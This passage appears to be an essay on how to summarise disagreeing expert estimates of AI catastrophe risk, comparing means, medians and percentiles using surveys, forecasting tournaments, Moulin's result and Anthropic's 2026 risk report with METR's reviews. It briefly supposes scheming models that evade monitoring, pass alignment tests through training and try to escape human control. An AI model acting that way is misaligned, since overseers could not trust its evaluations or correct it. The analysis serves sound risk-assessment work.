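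The questions were similar but not identical. The first group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Harvard audience answered an adapted version by choosing from ranges instead of writing a number. The 59 people at the existential risk summit answered a question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The summit and the Harvard event both attracted people who were already worried.

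The ratio in the last column falls as the median rises, because no answer can exceed 100%. An answer of 90% is 18 times a median of 5%, but less than twice a median of 50%. So the choice between mean and median matters most in groups where most people think the risk is low.

The conference poll came from a dispute over whether to use the mean or the median. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* covered researchers' probability that AI would cause human extinction, and gave the current figure as 5–10%. A commenter pointed out that those numbers were medians, and that the mean for extremely bad outcomes in the same survey was 14%. The market's creator then polled 21 people at the conference and got a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. The creator chose the mean because the market's rules mentioned a mean across surveys and a weighted mean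 of medians would be strange.

The 2023 survey is still the usual reference for researchers' views. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported a median answer of 10.0% when 241 language models from 33 developers were asked the 2023 question. The middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately.

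### What forecasting tournaments report

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, mostly reports medians. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts. They discussed the questions in teams and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

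| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

These medians don't show how widely the forecasts varied. The middle 90% of the non-zero forecasts of extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. Since 5% of these people said 37% or more, their mean must have been at least 1.85%. Seven more people answered zero, and including them would have made the geometric mean of odds zero too.

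The institute now runs a regular survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the panel considered a world where AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and another where it could match or surpass the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

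| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even if a reader thinks the two worlds equally likely, averaging their medians of 2% and 10% doesn't necessarily give the typical expert's overall estimate of the risk by 2100. Suppose three experts say 0%, 2% and 8% for slow progress and, in the same order, 40%, 10% and 9% for rapid progress. These figures have the same medians, which average 6%. But if each expert gives the two worlds equal weight, their overall estimates are 20%, 6% and 8.5%, so the median is 8.5%. The mean is 11.5% whether one averages over the experts or the worlds first.

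Superforecasters and experts seem to disagree far more about the worst outcomes than about serious accidents. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

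Past accuracy doesn't settle whose estimate deserves more weight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions from a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that skill at forecasting a year or two ahead carries over to the rest of the century.

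A median doesn't protect against a badly worded question either. In a 2023 survey by the institute, people's median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

### An optimist and a pessimist share a decision

Suppose two people accept the conditional risks in the four-theory example (0.1%, 1%, 10% and 80%) but disagree about the weights. A regulator has no reason to trust one more than the other, so it averages their weights.

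| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 34.7% | 10% | 80% |
| Equal mixture | 0.475 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.205 | 18.1% | 1% | 80% |

The pooled mean is halfway between the two means:

½ × 1.5% + ½ × 34.7% = 18.1%.

The optimist can affect only the first term. If new evidence convinced the optimist that catastrophe was impossible, that term would fall to zero and the pooled mean to 17.4%, half the pessimist's figure. The mean could not fall further unless the pessimist changed their mind or was given less weight.

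In the deployment example, the regulator would have to cut the pessimist's weight from 50% to about 1.4% to bring the pooled mean down to the 2% limit. The optimist therefore has a strong reason to attack the pessimist's competence as well as the evidence for scheming. The geometric mean of odds would produce a figure of 8.3% and give the optimist much more influence, with no floor on how far a lower estimate could pull the result down.

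The arithmetic treats pessimists and optimists alike. If the pessimist became certain of catastrophe, the pooled mean would rise to only 50.8%, because the optimist's estimate carries half the weight. But most proposed limits on catastrophic risk are far closer to zero than to 50%, so the minimum that the pessimist's half sets for the mean affects decisions, while the maximum set by the optimist's half hardly ever does.

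The institute has run a real version of this dispute, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI and discussing the issues with them at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The equally weighted average is 10.06%, and the sceptics' figure contributes only 0.06 percentage points of that. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the average would still have been about 10%.

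### What each summary makes people argue about

The optimist and the pessimist will focus on whatever could change the regulator's number. The next table shows how much some possible agreements would change it.

| What changes | Pooled mean | Pooled median | Pooled 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.1% | 1% | 80% |
| The pessimist moves 5 points of weight from B to A | 18.1% | 0.1% | 80% |
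| The pessimist moves 20 points from D to C | 11.1% | 1% | 80% |
| Both halve the risk under theory D, to 40% | 9.9% | 1% | 40% |
| The pessimist moves 31 points from D to C | 7.3% | 1% | 10% |

If the regulator uses the mean, the two sides will argue about scheming. Theory D supplies 91% of the pooled mean, so its weight and its conditional risk both matter a great deal. The two sides will look for evidence on whether training produces schemers and whether monitoring would catch one before it did serious damage. They will have almost no reason to discuss whether theory A is more likely than theory B.

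With the median, that neglected question matters most. Theory A has a pooled weight of 0.475, and raising it by 2.5 percentage points would cut the median tenfold. The optimist would therefore try to show that AI systems generalise well and rarely fail even in small ways. One advantage is that everyday use provides plenty of evidence about small failures. But both sides could agree completely about theories A and B and still disagree strongly about whether AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

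With the 95th percentile, the dispute is over whether theory D can be ruled out, because the figure stays at 80% until D's pooled weight falls to 5%. The optimist can't lower the weight that far alone, since the pessimist's half contributes 20 points. Anyone who has half the say and gives theory D more than 10% can keep the figure at 80%. The optimist would do best to propose a test that the pessimist would accept as evidence against scheming. Showing that a scheming system would cause a catastrophe only 40% of the time would also lower the figure, but would leave it far above any likely limit.

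### Exaggeration and Moulin's result

So far, both people have reported what they believe. But someone who knows how the regulator will combine the answers may get a result they prefer by exaggerating. Suppose a third person joins, with the original weights and a mean risk of 7.0%, and the regulator now asks each person for a single number. If all three answer honestly, they give 1.5%, 7.0% and 34.7%, which have a mean of 14.4% and a median of 7.0%.

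Suppose three people believe the risk is 1.5%, 7.0% and 34.7%, and each wants the final figure to be as close as possible to their own belief. If the regulator uses the mean, the pessimist can raise it to exactly 34.7% by claiming 95.6%. If the other two respond by claiming zero, the pessimist can claim 100%, which makes the mean 33.3%. The result stays close to the pessimist's belief because the pessimist can overstate by about 65 points, while the other two can understate by only 1.5 and 7.0.

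In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin published a result that explains why the median resists exaggeration. It applies when each person has a favourite value for the outcome and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. If the pessimist says 100% instead of 34.7%, the median is still 7.0%. The pessimist could change it only by giving a number below 7.0%, which would lower it. The optimist, likewise, could only raise it, and the person in the middle already has the result they want.

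Moulin also showed that a regulator can add fixed votes without giving people a reason to exaggerate. If it adds two votes at 20% before anyone answers, the five numbers are 1.5%, 7.0%, 20%, 20% and 34.7%, and the median is 20%. Always taking the second-highest answer, or any other fixed place in the order, also gives people no reason to exaggerate. So Moulin's result is a reason to prefer fractiles of people's answers to the mean, but not a reason to prefer the median to a more cautious fractile.

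Moulin's result protects only against people who misstate the outcome they want, which may differ from what they believe. A company eager to release a system may want the official risk to be zero, and would then report zero under any of these rules. The result also assumes that each person gives one number. If the regulator instead pools the weights on the four theories, an optimist can cut the pooled median from 1% to 0.1% by overstating theory A's weight by 5 points.

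Someone who can't gain by exaggerating may still gain by choosing who is on the panel. Adding two more optimists to the group of three cuts the median from 7.0% to 1.5%, and the mean from 14.4% to 9.3%. In the real surveys, the median was 5% among AI researchers and 25% at the summit on existential risk, so the choice of panel could matter a lot.

Paying for accurate forecasts of human extinction is difficult because nobody could collect the prize afterwards. For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the distant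 future, the lower figures deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small group who have often talked to one another.

Another approach is to let people revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study of this kind, in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. Revision may help people who misunderstood a question or overlooked evidence, but it won't stop anyone from exaggerating on purpose.

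### Too much influence or none

Optimists complain that any alarming theory with some weight can raise the mean. The optimist in the example gives theory D a weight of 1%, yet it accounts for 53% of the optimist's mean risk. Proposing a frightening theory takes much less work than refuting one, and a panel may be reluctant, out of politeness, to give any published idea a weight of zero. If the panel gave ten such theories 1% each, and each implied an 80% risk, they would add 8 percentage points to the mean.

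Part of the answer is that ten variations on the same worry should share the weight that worry deserves, instead of receiving 1% each. A panel can also give a poor theory less weight. But these replies work only if the panel is willing to give a well-known researcher's theory a weight as low as 0.01%. If it isn't, the optimists have a fair complaint about the panel, and its timidity will affect the decision through the mean.

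Pessimists complain that a minority's warning has no effect on the median. Suppose the pessimist finds strong evidence of scheming and raises theory D's weight from 40% to 85%, scaling down the other three. The optimist hasn't seen the evidence and keeps the same weights. The pooled mean almost doubles, to 35%, but the pooled median remains 1%. A regulator that watched only the median would learn of the danger after most people had accepted it, which could be too late.

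A defender of the median would say that the pessimist should show the optimist the evidence, because good evidence will change the optimist's weights and eventually move the median. This works when there is time to persuade people and the evidence is public, but it works badly when the evidence is confidential or the people who need persuading have money at stake. Using the median also means ignoring a minority whether it has new information or is simply more anxious.

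### "Low" risk at Anthropic

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

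METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The company's defenders could cite the first judgement, and its critics could cite the second.

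The two judgements are consistent because they describe different parts of a distribution. A person with the weights in the four-theory example could say that their middle estimate is 1% and also that they can't be 95% confident the risk is below 80%. Neither statement gives the mean. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Their best guess is 0.1%, but their mean is 2.1%, which is over the limit in the deployment example.

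The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If limited capabilities cut the risk under each of the four theories to a hundredth of its usual value, the mean is 0.07%. Once the models become more capable, the mean returns to 7.0%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which theory is true. A "low" rating that depends on limited capabilities could therefore become wrong very quickly.

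Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers with this much access may be able to agree with a best guess, but they would need far more access to rule out a theory like D, under which a model would try to look safe.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, AI that speeds up the research that produces its successors. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the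 company's early warning threshold.

Even a threshold based on what models can do, rather than on the probability of catastrophe, requires a choice of summary when people disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that it has at 30%. A rule that follows the more likely answer treats the threshold as uncrossed. A rule that requires 95% confidence that the threshold is uncrossed treats it as crossed. A rule that minimises expected loss treats it as crossed if missing a real crossing would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

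### What AI risk thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes some risks by their "expected harm", which is a mean, and others by how likely they are, in words. The company claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It calls severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour in general "very unlikely", and considers catastrophic harm from unknown general misalignment "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

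Words like these are compatible with very different means. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.4%. With 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%. Both readings are reasonable, but only the first is below a 2% limit.

Anthropic's proposal for legislation, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is vaguer still. It follows a California law in defining catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to serious death, injury or damage. Under the four-theory weights, the mean risk of 7.0% is surely material, but a developer could argue that a catastrophe under theory D is too speculative to be foreseeable, and that the risk on the theory it favours is only 0.1%. A regulator or a court would have to decide which of these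 numbers the definition refers to.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, identifies a problem that arises before anyone chooses a summary. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can check, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If that is right, a rule that requires 95% confidence would currently stop most releases. A rule based on the mean or the median would still give a number, but developers and their critics could reach very different numbers from the same evidence.

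Nuclear regulators could argue about the mean and the median because the hazard studies set out the branches and their weights. Applying a weighted logic tree to theories of AI, as in the four-theory example, is an analogy with that practice. Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown, general and context-dependent kinds, which resemble the branches of such a tree, but the claims about them are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers.

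The "conditional trees" that the Forecasting Research Institute developed for AI questions between 2022 and 2023 also resemble logic trees. They link forecasts of observable events and help forecasters find the questions whose answers would be most informative about the eventual risk. A logic tree instead branches on which theory is true, which people may never observe directly. An optimist and a pessimist could use the two together, agreeing first on what each theory predicts for the next few years, and then on how far each result should shift the weights they give the theories.
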